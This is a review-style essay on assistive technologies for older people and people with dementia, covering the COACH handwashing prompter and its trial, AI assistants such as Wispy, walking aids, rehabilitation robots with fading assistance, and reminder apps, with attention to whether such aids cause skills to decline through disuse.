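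Boger, Poupart and colleagues published the point values for a forerunner of this model in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (2005). Finishing the whole task added 300 points and each new step added 3. Each prompt subtracted 4, 5 or 7 points, depending on how specific it was. With these values, a light prompt is worth giving if it raises the chance of finishing by little more than one percentage point, so the designers had set a low penalty for interrupting people. Hoey and colleagues later increased the penalty for prompts when the person was aware of what she was doing. They penalized detailed prompts more heavily because these could make her feel less independent.

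The designers set all these values by hand. Boger and colleagues point out that engineers can learn from data how people respond to prompts, but not how much each outcome is worth. They hoped to adjust the values by having carers criticise the resulting policies. Hoey and colleagues thought the values should come from users too.

The elaborate model had only a modest advantage over simpler ones. In simulations weighted towards the expected mix of users, it scored 4.8 points on average, not significantly more than the 4.6 for a hand-written rule. For simulated users who were the least impaired and fully aware, the model scored 8.3 points and never prompting at all scored 9.7, so even by its designers' own scoring, COACH helped these users slightly too much.

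### The trial in Toronto

Mihailidis and colleagues recruited eight residents, but one developed health problems and another became aggressive. The remaining six were aged 73 to 92. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking, one woman scored in the severe range (0 to 9) and the others in the moderate range (10 to 19).

Each resident washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, 40 times in all. For the first two weeks (phase A1), a carer stayed and helped as usual. For the next two (B1), she asked the resident to wash, left the room, and returned only if COACH called her or she was worried. The researchers then used a reversal design, removing COACH for two weeks (A2) and bringing it back for the last two (B2).

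| Participant (memory score at the start) | Steps done without the carer, out of 5: A1, B1, A2, B2 | Carer interactions per session: A1, B1, A2, B2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 (5) | 0.1, 1.8, 0.6, 0.9 | 14.1, 10.6, 16.2, 20.6 |
| S3 (12) | 5.0, 5.0, 4.9, 5.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.2, 0.0 |
| S4 (10) | 3.6, 5.0, 4.5, 5.0 | 2.6, 0.0, 1.4, 0.0 |
| S5 (19) | 3.3, 4.1, 3.8, 4.9 | 4.4, 2.6, 3.8, 0.3 |
| S6 (12) | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.3, 0.0 |
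| S8 (11) | 4.6, 5.0, 4.5, 5.0 | 1.9, 1.3, 2.2, 2.6 |

With COACH, the five people with moderate dementia completed 11 per cent more handwashing steps without the carer's help, 4.9 on average instead of 4.4. They also needed about 60 per cent fewer interactions with her. (One table in the paper gives 66 per cent, but the individual averages give about 60.) Participants S3 and S6 could already wash their hands almost without help, so most of the gain came from S4 and S5.

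The scores for S8 are hard to reconcile with the description of her. She regularly left out the soap, ignored COACH's prompts to use it, and responded only to the carer. Yet the table lists her as completing all five steps without the carer in both COACH phases. If that is a scoring error, the true gain for the group is smaller than 11 per cent.

Mihailidis and colleagues judged 78 per cent of the system's actions clinically correct, but in 433 of the 580 correct actions COACH rightly did nothing. Its prompts were needless slightly more often than they were correct (152 against 147), and it missed 18 errors. About 70 per cent of the needless prompts told people to use the soap, and more than half of those came after they had finished washing. The designers had let the system's estimate of whether someone had washed drift slowly back towards "not washed", in case it had wrongly registered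 the person as done, so people who took a long time over the towel were told to start again.

When COACH prompted her by mistake, S6, who needed almost no help, would ask what she had done and then tell it to "Shut up". People confused or frustrated by a false prompt were less likely to finish the task, even if the next prompt was right. Missed errors caused less frustration, but the person usually couldn't complete the task afterwards without the carer. A designer choosing the costs in the model has to compare these two kinds of harm.

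S5, an 81-year-old man, had the highest memory score of the six, but among those with moderate dementia he completed the fewest steps without the carer. He responded well to COACH, completing the step after 43 per cent of its correct prompts. He needed the carer more than four times per session at the start, but only about once in three sessions by the last phase. However, he also followed wrong prompts more readily than the others. He would then go back to a step he had already finished, get confused, and need more help than usual from the carer to continue.

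S1, who was 88 and had severe dementia, completed an average of 1.3 steps without the carer when using COACH and 0.4 when not. She needed the carer about fifteen times per session either way. She completed a step after 5 of 33 correct prompts in the first COACH phase and after none of 40 in the second. Her memory score fell from 5 to 3 during the study. COACH could only explain a step in more detail or show it on a screen, which is little help to someone who can no longer act on what she hears and sees. Mihailidis and colleagues expected that people like her would need a carer's physical help with some steps. Severity alone doesn't explain who benefited, though, since S5 washed less well than people with much lower memory scores.

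### The second phase without COACH

The average for the five people with moderate dementia fell from 4.8 handwashing steps to 4.5 when the researchers removed COACH, and rose to 5.0 when they brought it back. Mihailidis and colleagues concluded that people did better because they were using the device, not because they had learned to wash their hands. These results are good evidence of an immediate gain.

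The two phases without COACH give a first indication of its lasting effect. The five people completed an average of 4.3 steps without the carer's help before they used COACH and 4.5 after two weeks with it. S4 improved from 3.6 to 4.5 and S5 from 3.3 to 3.8, while the other three changed by 0.1 or less. Nobody with moderate dementia showed a clear loss. Avorn and Langer's residents got worse at a puzzle after only four sessions of help, so two weeks is long enough for some kinds of harm to appear.

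The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that COACH caused the small improvement. Daily practice may have helped, and four of the five also had higher memory scores at the end of the study than at the start. We can learn little from the result about people who might use such a system for years. Mihailidis and colleagues suggested introducing it in early dementia because it hadn't harmed S3 and S6, who were already capable, but two people with 20 sessions each are weak evidence for that.

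The phases without COACH don't measure unaided performance, because the carer was in the room and stepped in whenever she thought it necessary. COACH often waited longer than most carers would, and sometimes the person resumed the task after a pause. People completed a step in response to only 30 of the 147 correct prompts, so some of the benefit may have come from the carer leaving the room. To test this, the trial needed another phase in which she waited outside with COACH switched off.

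### A carer's prompts or a machine's

On the trial's scale of functional independence, a step done after a prompt from COACH scored seven out of seven, while a step done after a prompt from the carer scored between one and four. A woman who reached for the soap after hearing "Please use the soap" therefore counted as fully independent if the prompt came from COACH, but not if it came from her carer.

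Independence from a carer, which Mihailidis and colleagues set out to measure, has real value. Hoey and colleagues note that depending on a carer can make people feel angry and helpless, especially in the bathroom. A machine could give them more privacy and give relatives some rest. The person also still does the washing herself. *Enhancing prompt perception in dementia*, a study of visual and spoken cues, distinguishes extending people's abilities from having a carer or a machine do the task for them. COACH extends people's abilities, unlike a tap that turns itself on.

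But a woman who needs the loudspeaker is still dependent, now on a computer, and if it fails, she needs the carer again. The computer's prompts may also be worse. Boger and colleagues had an actor play a person with dementia while an experienced carer gave either her own prompts or those chosen by the computer policy of the time. Thirty other professional carers watched the recordings without knowing that a computer had chosen some of the prompts. They rated the human carer higher on all five criteria, including timing and level of detail.

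The trial left little room for residents' choices. Substitute decision-makers gave written consent for the residents to take part. This may be the only way to include people with advanced dementia in research, but it doesn't settle whether someone wants to wash her hands on a particular day. S8 often answered the soap prompt with "No thank you, I don't want to", but COACH had no microphone and couldn't hear her. In one session that Hoey and colleagues describe, it prompted her to use the soap at 31 seconds, played the video at 49 and called the carer at just over 70. The carer pointed to the soap, and S8 used it.

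Persisting after a refusal may be justified, because hygiene protects other residents and the person may wrongly believe she has already washed. But COACH treated a refusal as a failure to respond, and its model then selected stronger help. The nurse who kept putting slippers on a resident after she said no was at least aware that she had refused, whereas COACH did not register refusals at all.

### Later prompting systems

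COACH had trouble when an earlier study ran it without supervision or individual adjustment, according to Murali Dharan, Alam and Mihailidis in *Speech-based prompting system to assist with activities of daily living*. Its hand tracker relied on skin colour and failed with darker skin, rolled-up sleeves and bald heads. Wrong tracking can lead to wrong prompts, so some people would have got worse help because of how they looked.

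Murali Dharan and colleagues replaced the camera with conversation. At each of the five steps, their version asks a question, such as whether the tap is on, and then asks the person to confirm the answer. With ten healthy adults, it identified completed steps with 97.5 per cent accuracy. It will probably be less accurate with people with dementia, who may not remember whether they have used the soap. The questions also interrupt people who are managing well, which the original COACH tried to avoid.

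Other systems leave the timing to the user. *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* cites a review of 30 studies of prompting systems, which range from automatic home sensors to apps in which the user presses "next" for each instruction. Such an app leaves the user in control, but she has to remember that she is doing a task and that the app can help, which may be hardest for the people who most need prompts.

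The review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* describes Ed, a mobile robot that can prompt people in the room where they are, guiding them through making tea and washing their hands. *Conversational System as Assistant Tool in Reminiscence Therapy* reports that in a study of Ed with ten participants, people who were very confused ignored the robot in around 40 per cent of cases. S8 had already shown with COACH that people don't always respond to spoken prompts.

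*Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance (2025)* describes a robot with four levels of verbal help. At the lowest level, it only states the task. At the next, it encourages the person with words such as "Keep at it". It then asks a question such as "Is there anything missing?", and at the highest level it gives a direct instruction. A language model writes each sentence based on the level and the person's latest behaviour. The question leaves the person to find the missing step herself, whereas even COACH's lightest prompts named the next step, so the person didn't have to remember it.

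Some of this research also uses language models to simulate patients. Wang and Yuan (2026), in *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living*, explain that developers lack detailed data on how people with dementia behave during daily tasks, partly because such data are so private. Their simulator generates a patient's words and gestures, and 14 dementia-care experts rated how realistic 112 of its turns were. *MEMOR-E (2026)*, which describes a robot for people with Alzheimer's disease, used a language model to generate the answers of nine fictional patients. Simulated patients can help developers find clumsy prompts before a real person hears them. They can't replace a trial of lasting effects, because a simulated patient loses a skill through disuse only if somebody programs it to.

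Some new assistants step in before the person gets stuck. In *Beyond Reactive Assistance* (2026), a volunteer wearing a camera and brain-wave sensors sat in front of a beer, a Coke and a Sprite, with another participant playing a family member. The software classified the volunteer's brain signals as a state of learning, recognised the other person, and then used ChatGPT to start a conversation. The volunteer had made no mistake, so the COACH researchers would have scored such a prompt as a false alarm. Some people may welcome the conversation even if they don't need help, but the designers have to find that out separately.

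CrossSense, the most prominent of the new prompting systems, is a pair of smart glasses with an AI assistant called Wispy. It won the £1 million Longitude Prize on Dementia in March 2026. Another finalist, a Portuguese system called AUTONOMOUS, learns a person's habits from sensors and a smartwatch and prompts them through their routines. The University of Sussex, whose researchers helped to develop CrossSense, says Wispy can see and hear what the user does. An assistant with this ability could at least detect when the user refuses a prompt.

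*Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia* (Elton, 2026) describes 71-year-old Carole Greig making a hot drink with the glasses on. Wispy told her that the kettle had boiled, asked her to pour the water carefully, and said where the milk was. Greig lives alone, does her own housework and is still very independent, though she finds some everyday tasks disorienting. She said Wispy would be "like having your own carer living in". She was demonstrating the device to a journalist, so Wispy may have talked more than usual, but she probably didn't need every instruction, and she seemed to enjoy them as company.

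Researchers at Sussex ran a preliminary test of CrossSense with 23 pairs of people with dementia and their carers, according to the Big Issue, the magazine that published Elton's article. The people with dementia named 46 per cent of household objects correctly without the glasses, 82 per cent with them, and 78 per cent an hour after taking them off. The last result is encouraging, but they may simply have remembered names they had just heard, and an hour is too short to show what happens to someone who wears the glasses every day. De Poli, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation by Design*, who evaluated the finalists independently for the prize's judges, list whether the benefits last in real life among the open questions.

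Nesta's *AI smart glasses companion announced as winner* says that the assistant, Wispy, adapts to the wearer's needs as their dementia progresses. This is risky if the software can't tell the effects of the disease from those of lack of practice. Suppose a man stops finding the milk by himself because Wispy always tells him where it is. The software may treat this as a sign that his dementia has advanced and give him more help, which leaves him with even less practice. If he sometimes made a hot drink with Wispy silent, and someone nearby in case he got stuck, it would show how much he can still do.

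## Walking aids and rehabilitation robots

A walking frame or powered chair may weaken its user's legs through disuse, or it may keep them moving when they would otherwise have stayed in an armchair. Few studies of these aids have had the comparison group needed to tell which effect occurred.

### Canes, bath benches and handrails

*Effectiveness of assistive technology and environmental interventions in maintaining independence* (Mann, Ottenbacher and colleagues, 1999) reported a trial of 104 frail older people living at home in western New York. The researchers assessed what each person could do and how the home was laid out. Half of the participants, chosen at random, received the devices and home changes that the assessment called for, and the other half continued with their usual care.

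Most of the equipment was simple. The university's account of the trial, *Low-Tech Devices, Home Adaptations Preserve Independence, Reduce Health-Care Costs* (Baker, 1999), mentions bath benches, kitchen aids, canes, walkers and tools for people who have trouble with fine hand movements. People in the treatment group received about 14 devices each over 18 months, and their homes had 69 alterations in all, such as handrails and lower shelves. The control group obtained about two devices each and eight alterations from other services.

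Both groups lost function, but the control group lost more. The researchers used the Functional Independence Measure, which scores everyday tasks from 1 to 7. A score of 5 means somebody has to stand by, and a score of 4 means somebody has to give a little physical help. In the control group, the average score fell from 5.43 to 4.77 for walking and from 5.29 to 4.09 for dressing. In the treatment group, dressing scores did not decline significantly, and neither did the walking scores of members who had received walking equipment.

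The walking result is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out the treated people who got no walking equipment. The scale also doesn't measure unaided performance, since someone who walks alone with a frame still scores 6. The trial therefore shows that people with suitable equipment needed less help from others for a year and a half, but not whether their legs ended up stronger or weaker than they would have been without it. Mann and colleagues found that pain increased more in the control group. People in less pain may have moved more, though that is only a guess.

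Health care cost an average of $14,173 per person in the treatment group and $31,610 in the control group. Baker also writes that the control group spent four times as much, but by these figures it spent a little over twice as much. The control group spent significantly more on institutional care and on visits from nurses and case managers, but total spending on staff who came to the home did not differ significantly. A few long nursing home stays can greatly change the average of 52 people, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

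PEDro, a database that rates physiotherapy trials, gave the trial by Mann and colleagues six points out of ten. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in, but the people enrolling participants could have known which group came next, and the analysis did not keep everyone in their randomly assigned group. Later evidence is mixed. *The Effectiveness of Assistive Technologies for Older Adults*, which searched for trials from 2009 to 2019, found 19 randomised trials of very different devices, including mobility aids, and eight of the trials showed a significant benefit.

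### Walking frames and scooters

A walking frame takes weight off the legs and gives the user a wider base to stand on. But frame users fall more often than other people, and in care homes this is true even after accounting for differences in balance. Whitney, O'Connell and colleagues (2026), in *Frame fit*, suggest that long use may dull the quick leg reactions that stop a stumble becoming a fall, because those reactions adapt to the situations the legs are put in. A frame can also get in the way of the user's foot.

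There is a fear that walking frames weaken people by letting their muscles go unused, but this research has not measured that effect. *Factors Influencing the Use of Walking Aids by Frail Elderly People* reports weaker knees among day-centre visitors who used an aid than among those who walked without one. But it compared the two groups at a single point in time, so weak knees may have been the reason people used an aid. *The central nervous system adjusts muscle synergy structure*, a study of four-wheeled walkers, reports that it remains unclear why their users have a higher risk of falling.

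Mobility scooters replace walking more completely than walking aids do. In the one randomised trial, *Effect of motorized scooters on physical performance and mobility* (2007), Hoenig, Pieper and colleagues lent scooters for three months to people with arthritis who could still walk. Sixteen of the 22 scooter users rode at least four days a week. The change in how far they could walk in six minutes did not differ significantly from the change among people without scooters. Four scooter users reported nine accidents, mostly minor collisions.

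This is reassuring, but it covers only three months, and most owners keep a scooter for years. Thoreau (2015), in *The impact of mobility scooters on their users*, adds that more people in the scooter group already used wheelchairs, so some may only have switched from a wheelchair to a scooter. Thoreau found just two studies that measured the physical effects of scooters, and their results were opposite.

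The other study, *Effect of motorized scooters on quality of life and cardiovascular risk*, compared the medical records of 102 patients in the year before and the year after they received a scooter. Their average fasting blood glucose rose from 119 to 133 milligrams per decilitre, and 18.7 per cent developed diabetes. The 28 per cent who returned a questionnaire reported better quality of life in every category. They estimated that they used the scooter four hours a day and walked for half an hour. The study had no comparison group, and people often get a scooter when their health is already failing, so it is unclear how much of the rise in blood sugar came from the scooter.

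Mobility scooters may weaken some users' legs while also helping them get to shops, see friends and spend time outdoors. In a British survey of 480 scooter users that Thoreau describes, 74 per cent said they would not make the same trips without the scooter.

### Wearable robots

A wearable walking robot, or exoskeleton, straps to the body and helps move the legs. *Effect of Wearable Exoskeleton Robots on Muscle Activation and Gait Parameters* notes that wearing one can reduce the work muscles do. This is welcome on a long walk but could weaken someone who wore the robot all day.

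The results are more encouraging when older people use such a robot for exercise. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exercise with a wearable hip-assist robot improved physical function and walking efficiency*, randomly assigned 60 healthy people with an average age of about 76 to exercise with or without EX1, a hip robot made by Samsung. Both groups did 18 one-hour sessions of stairs, obstacles and walking. Everyone took the tests without the robot:

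| Average walking speed, metres per second | Exercise with the robot | Exercise without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| After six weeks | 1.35 | 1.26 |
| Three months later | 1.32 | 1.22 |

Three months after the last session, the robot group was 0.14 metres per second faster than at the start and the other group 0.05, so adding the robot produced a lasting gain of 0.09. The robot's help did no harm here, possibly because therapists adjusted its assistance and gave rests so that people found the exercise "somewhat hard" to "hard". The trial was small, some of its authors worked for Samsung, and it did not study people who put on a robot to avoid effort.

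A device can slow people down while they wear it, even when their unaided walking improves after training with it. In *Pattern-Matched Powered Gait Orthosis Training in Patients with Neurological Gait Impairment*, 39 patients trained with a powered hip brace. Before training, they walked 300 metres in six minutes without the brace and 275 with it. After training, they walked 331.5 metres without it and 304.2 with it. Their unaided walking improved by about 30 metres, but because there was no control group, the improvement can't be attributed to the brace.

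Trials of everyday use at home have found little evidence of benefit. *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* reports no significant benefit over a wheelchair alone, but the veterans used their exoskeletons for only 86 minutes a week. *Effect of an exosuit on daily life gait performance* compared two groups of 16 people with spinal cord injuries, one of which trained with a soft robotic suit. The suit group walked nine minutes more per day at home, with a confidence interval from six minutes less to 25 minutes more.

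### Why perfect correction can reduce effort

Rehabilitation robots hold a patient's arm or leg and help it through a movement such as reaching or stepping. Engineers have tested them mostly on stroke patients, many of them older, and people with spinal cord injuries. The first designs pulled the limb back whenever it left the planned path. This keeps the movement accurate, but the patient may contribute less and less to it.

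*Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) uses the term "slacking" for a drop in effort, muscle output or attention during training. It cites a study in which people with partial spinal cord injuries used 60 per cent less energy in a stiffly controlled walking robot than when therapists moved their legs by hand. In another study, stroke patients practised reaching with a more yielding robot that adapted to their weakness, and let it do most of the work of lifting the arm.

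The patients need not have decided to be lazy, though the word sounds like an accusation. According to *Neuromotor recovery from stroke*, models of this kind of learning treat it as a trade-off between error and effort. If the robot removes the error, the body can reduce its effort without making more errors. The patient then practises a different task from the one she needs at home, where no robot will lift her arm.

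### A rule for fading assistance

Engineers can counter slacking by making the robot reduce its help a little after every attempt. In its simplest form, the rule is:

*next assistance* = *f* × *present assistance* + *g* × *error*

The gain *g* sets how strongly the robot responds to an error. The forgetting factor *f* sets how much of its current assistance the robot keeps. At *f* = 1 the robot keeps all of it, and at *f* = 0.8 it drops a fifth each time unless an error makes it add some back.

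Suppose a patient's leg falls short by 10 units of force, and the error is this deficit minus the assistance. With *g* = 0.5 and no assistance at the start, the robot supplies:

| Attempt | Assistance if *f* = 1 | Assistance if *f* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| After many attempts | 10.0 | 7.1 |

With *f* = 1, the robot keeps adding help until no error remains, and then continues to supply all 10 units. With *f* = 0.8, its help settles at about 7.1 units. At that level it drops a fifth of its help, about 1.4 units, and adds back the same amount, which is half of the remaining error of 2.9. The patient must supply the other 2.9 units herself, or the error remains. If she recovers enough to reduce the deficit to 4, the assistance falls to 2.9 without anyone changing the settings.

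### Relaxing faster than the patient

The patient's nervous system seems to follow a similar rule, increasing muscle force after an error and otherwise letting it decline. The robot and the patient then both correct the same error, and whichever reduces its force more slowly ends up doing more of the work.

An invented extension of the example shows this. Let the patient's own force follow the same rule as the robot's, with *g* = 0.5 for both and a forgetting factor of 0.76 for the patient. The error is now whatever remains of the 10 units after both have contributed. After many attempts the shares are:

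| Robot's forgetting factor | Robot supplies | Patient supplies | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 2.3 |

In the top row, the patient stops contributing altogether, even though she responds to every error she experiences. In the bottom row, she supplies most of the effort, but the movement is further from perfect.

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a more detailed version of the rule by finding the assistance that minimises a weighted sum of error and robot force. In their solution, the robot's forgetting factor must be lower than the human's, so the robot must reduce its force faster than the person does. They estimated the average human factor as 0.76 from earlier experiments. With that value and their chosen weights, the robot's factor is 0.4.

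The researchers tested this on ten healthy adults aged 23 to 39. As each person walked on a treadmill, a robot pushed one leg upward during every step to imitate an impairment, and the person gradually learned to counter the push. In some sessions the robot also applied an opposing force as assistance. To check whether people had learned, the researchers switched off the forces without warning. Someone who has learned to resist a push keeps resisting briefly after it stops, so their next step goes wrong.

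With assistance, people made smaller errors from the start, and the robot then reduced its help. The help never reached zero, because the robot kept reacting to the small variations normal in anyone's steps. When Emken and colleagues set the robot to ignore these variations, the help faded out completely and people learned to counter the whole push.

Four people also tried a robot with a forgetting factor of 0.9, which relaxed more slowly than the average person. It ended up cancelling 62, 88, 99 and 117 per cent of the push. When the forces stopped, these people showed much less sign of learning.

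The experiment demonstrates the mechanism well, but Emken and colleagues say that it was not rehabilitation. The volunteers were young and adapted within minutes, while recovery from a stroke takes months. People's forgetting factors also varied a good deal around 0.76, so a robot set for the average could take over from some of them. *Model-based optimisation for the personalisation of robot-assisted gait training* (2025) still treats the choice of these settings for each patient as an open question.

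### Trials with patients

There is little evidence that fading assistance improves recovery. When engineers added a forgetting factor to the arm robot that stroke patients had relied on, so that its help gradually faded, the patients made more effort and their movements became only slightly less accurate. That is a good result during training, but it doesn't show that the patients could do more at home afterwards.

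Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe a comparison in which stroke patients who trained with an arm robot that adapted to their performance gained more than earlier patients who had used one that didn't. The comparison relied on historical data, not random assignment. The adaptive robot also had a forgetting factor of 1, meaning its help did not fade automatically, so the result supports adjusting help to performance but is not evidence for fading it.

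Several other comparisons in their review found no difference. Patients who got help only after starting a movement themselves did no better than those who practised without help. A randomised trial found no significant difference between a robot that assisted reaching and one that resisted it. But in one trial of a hand robot, people who received more robotic help gained more than those who did part of their practice unaided. The effort a patient puts into each movement is evidently not all that matters. Help may let a weak patient complete many more movements, or make her feel that trying is worthwhile.

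Trials comparing robots with ordinary therapy also conflict. Patients in the early months after a stroke walked better when they trained on a robotic gait trainer in addition to physiotherapy. In another trial, adding the Lokomat, a robot that moves the legs on a treadmill, to conventional therapy made no significant difference. In two further trials, people who had had a stroke long before improved substantially more with therapists than with the Lokomat. Slacking could explain this, but therapists differ from machines in more than how they gradually reduce their help.

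Newer reviews have not settled the matter. Chiu, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Controlled Exoskeletons Show Improved Function and Neuroplasticity Compared to Passive Control*, found better results after spinal cord injury with exoskeletons that respond to the wearer's bioelectrical signals. This fits the idea that the patient has to start the movement, but the actively and passively controlled exoskeletons also differ in many other ways. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of wearable lower-limb robotic exoskeleton–assisted gait training*, still call the comparative effects of wearable exoskeletons after stroke uncertain.

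### When fading is wrong

Fading assumes that the patient can take over what the robot gives up. That is often reasonable after a stroke, but in a progressive disease it may be true for only a few months. With *f* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.5, the rule always leaves 29 per cent of the deficit uncovered. If the deficit grows from 10 units to 14, the shortfall grows from 2.9 to 4.0, and a patient who can't make it up falls further short each month. That patient needs a device that covers the whole deficit, perhaps with occasional practice at whatever she can still do.

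Fading also works by letting people make errors, and some errors do more harm than others. Missing a cup in a clinic does no damage, and Emken and colleagues think that for tasks like this, making errors larger may teach people faster than reducing them. But an error on the stairs can break a hip. The designers of COACH faced a similar choice between prompting someone needlessly and leaving them stuck, though being stuck at a washbasin is less dangerous than falling.

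The trial by Whitney and colleagues shows why caution is sensible. They enrolled 117 people who used walking frames, with an average age of 83, and randomly assigned about half to six months of home exercises. These included balance practice with so little hand support that the person felt "somewhat wobbly". During those six months, the exercise group fell 52 times and the usual-care group 24 times. After a year the totals were 81 and 43, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. One person in the exercise group accounted for 23 of the falls. Balance and walking speed did not improve significantly more with the exercises than with usual care.

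Only one recorded fall happened during the exercises. Whitney and colleagues think people may have spent more time on their feet before they became steadier. Regular visits from a physiotherapist may also have made the exercise group report falls more fully, and the trial had half the participants it needed. The trial doesn't prove that practising with less support is dangerous for frail people, but it gives no reason to assume that it is safe. A physiotherapist can reduce support while the person wears a harness, as Emken's volunteers did, and leave the walking frame beside the bed for night-time trips to the bathroom.

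## Reminder apps and satellite navigation

A phone can take over mental work much as a scooter takes over walking. Someone who sets an alarm for her evening pills doesn't have to keep them in mind all afternoon. People did this kind of cognitive offloading with shopping lists and wall calendars long before they had phones. Critics fear that memory weakens from disuse when a device does the remembering. The most alarming version of this fear, known as "digital dementia", is that a lifetime of using digital technology leaves people with worse memory and thinking in old age.

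Reminder apps mostly support prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. A woman who plans to phone her sister at four has to retain the plan and also think of it at four without a prompt. A written list helps only with retaining the plan, while an alarm labelled "phone Anna" also helps with the timing. *Smartphone apps benefit memory and quality of life* (Siegfreid, 2024) reports that prospective memory often declines early in Alzheimer's disease, and people then forget to take their medicines.

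### A trial of smartphone memory aids

In *Using smartphone technology to improve prospective memory functioning*, Scullin and colleagues (2022) trained 52 people to use a smartphone memory aid for four weeks. The participants were about 75 on average and had either mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that leaves most daily activities intact. The researchers randomly assigned each person a reminder app or a voice recorder app. According to ICAA's *An app for that* (2021), Michael Scullin, who led the trial, chose smartphones because people tend to abandon pagers and other single-purpose aids that can mark their owner as impaired.

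After four weeks, participants reported much better everyday remembering. In structured interviews the improvement had an effect size of 1.75, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. Participants also completed about 52 per cent of the tasks the researchers set them, such as phoning the laboratory on certain days. People who used their app more did better on these tasks, and their care partners saw greater improvement in activities such as shopping and handling money. This held after the researchers adjusted for age, memory at the start and earlier experience with smartphones.

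Because everybody in the trial had an aid, however, the random assignment can show whether one app works better than the other, but not how either compares with no app. Participants knew they had just received training and a new tool, so some of the reported improvement may reflect hope or gratitude. The 52 per cent on the set tasks is also hard to judge without knowing how many calls similar people would have remembered unaided.

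The reminder app did better in the first week, and the recorder did better in the fourth. A recorder normally plays a message only when its owner opens it, so people who used one may have had to build a habit of checking their plans. That would fit the idea that people get more practice when an aid does less for them. But the difference was modest, and the trial did not test this explanation.

A smaller experiment, reported in *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors* (Hackett, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), did include a condition without the app. Ten people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia did everyday tasks in a laboratory. They completed more tasks with the phone's reminders than without them, and put less effort into checking. Without the reminders, the people who checked more also completed more tasks. The app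 therefore helped immediately but reduced a habit that may help people manage alone. A longer study could test whether people check less after months with the app and then do worse without it.

Scullin's group and its partners have planned a larger trial with 200 people, half of them from poor, rural or otherwise digitally disadvantaged backgrounds. The University of Texas at Austin says the trial will test how long the benefits last. According to the trial listing on DecenTrialz, the comparison group will use a paper memory system, so the trial will show whether a phone works better than paper. It won't show what offloading does to memory, because both groups will be offloading.

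### Eighteen months of reminders

*Effects of the Digital App* (Ghani, Thant and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of SMART4MD, a tablet app that reminded people about medicines and medical appointments and also offered memory games and photographs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment in Spain and Sweden, each with a family carer, to the app or to usual care alone, and followed them for 18 months.

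At every follow-up, participants took the 30-point memory and thinking test that the COACH researchers also used. A reminder app can't help with this test, so the scores measure unaided performance. Over the 18 months, the average fell from 25.51 to 25.43 with the app and from 25.63 to 25.26 without it. The lasting effect is therefore +0.29 points, small enough that chance could explain it. At the last test, the app group was 0.17 points ahead, with a confidence interval from 0.27 behind to 0.61 ahead. The app is therefore unlikely to have lowered scores by even half a point on average.

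This is the best evidence here against the claim that relying on a device to remember things weakens memory in general, but it has limits. The test asks people to recall words and the date, and someone could do well on it after losing the habit of thinking of her pills at eight o'clock. About 40 per cent of participants dropped out. Half of the users whose records the researchers analysed opened the app 125 times or fewer in the first year, or about once every three days at most, which may be too little use to do harm.

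It may also have been too little to help much. At 18 months, 47 per cent of the app group and 39 per cent of the others were taking both of the medicines that nurses checked by counting pills, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scores for shopping, cooking and similar activities fell by nearly the same amount in both groups. The app group scored 0.75 points higher on quality of life, on a scale from 13 to 52, but the researchers' originally planned analysis of this outcome found no significant difference.

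### Alexa as a memory aid

Voice assistants may suit people who forget passwords or struggle with small buttons. *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* (Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the VOICE-COG programme with 30 people in Australia who said they had a diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Half received an Amazon Alexa device with a screen. A psychologist helped each of these people and a care partner choose two or three goals, such as attending a weekly activity or taking medicine on time, and Alexa then gave reminders at home for 12 weeks. The other half received factsheets by email.

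Nine of the 15 people with Alexa met or exceeded their goals by their own account. The Alexa group also reported using more memory strategies than the comparison group, by 5.0 points, though the confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 10.1. A questionnaire about strategies is likely to count the use of reminders and lists, so a person with a new reminder device may score higher without remembering anything better. The Alexa group's ratings of their own memory ability hardly changed (42.1 to 42.2), and their care partners saw no clear difference in memory or daily functioning.

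Yiannis and colleagues designed the trial to test whether the programme was practical, and the trial was too small to show much about the programme's effects. Several participants shared an email address with their care partner, so some answers may have come from the partner. The researchers withdrew the device's cooking assistant after two weeks because people had trouble getting through the recipes by voice.

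Another study, *Feasibility and Usage of a Virtual Assistant Device*, followed 52 housebound people with cognitive impairment in the United States who had just started receiving delivered meals. They had six weeks of meals alone, then six weeks of meals and basic use of Alexa, then six weeks of more advanced use. They enjoyed setting reminders and playing music, and measures of memory, mood and walking speed improved. But everyone went through the phases in the same order, so the improvement could have come from regular meals, repeating the same tests, or attention from the research team.

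The table shows how far the trials with a comparison condition tested people without the aid.

| Study | Comparison | Test without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Scullin and colleagues (52 people, 4 weeks) | Reminder app or voice recorder app | None |
| Hackett and colleagues (10 people, laboratory) | Reminder app or control condition | Everyday tasks, but not after long use |
| Ghani and colleagues (1,078 people, 18 months) | Reminder app or usual care | General memory and thinking |
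| Yiannis and colleagues (30 people, 12 weeks) | Alexa or factsheets | None |

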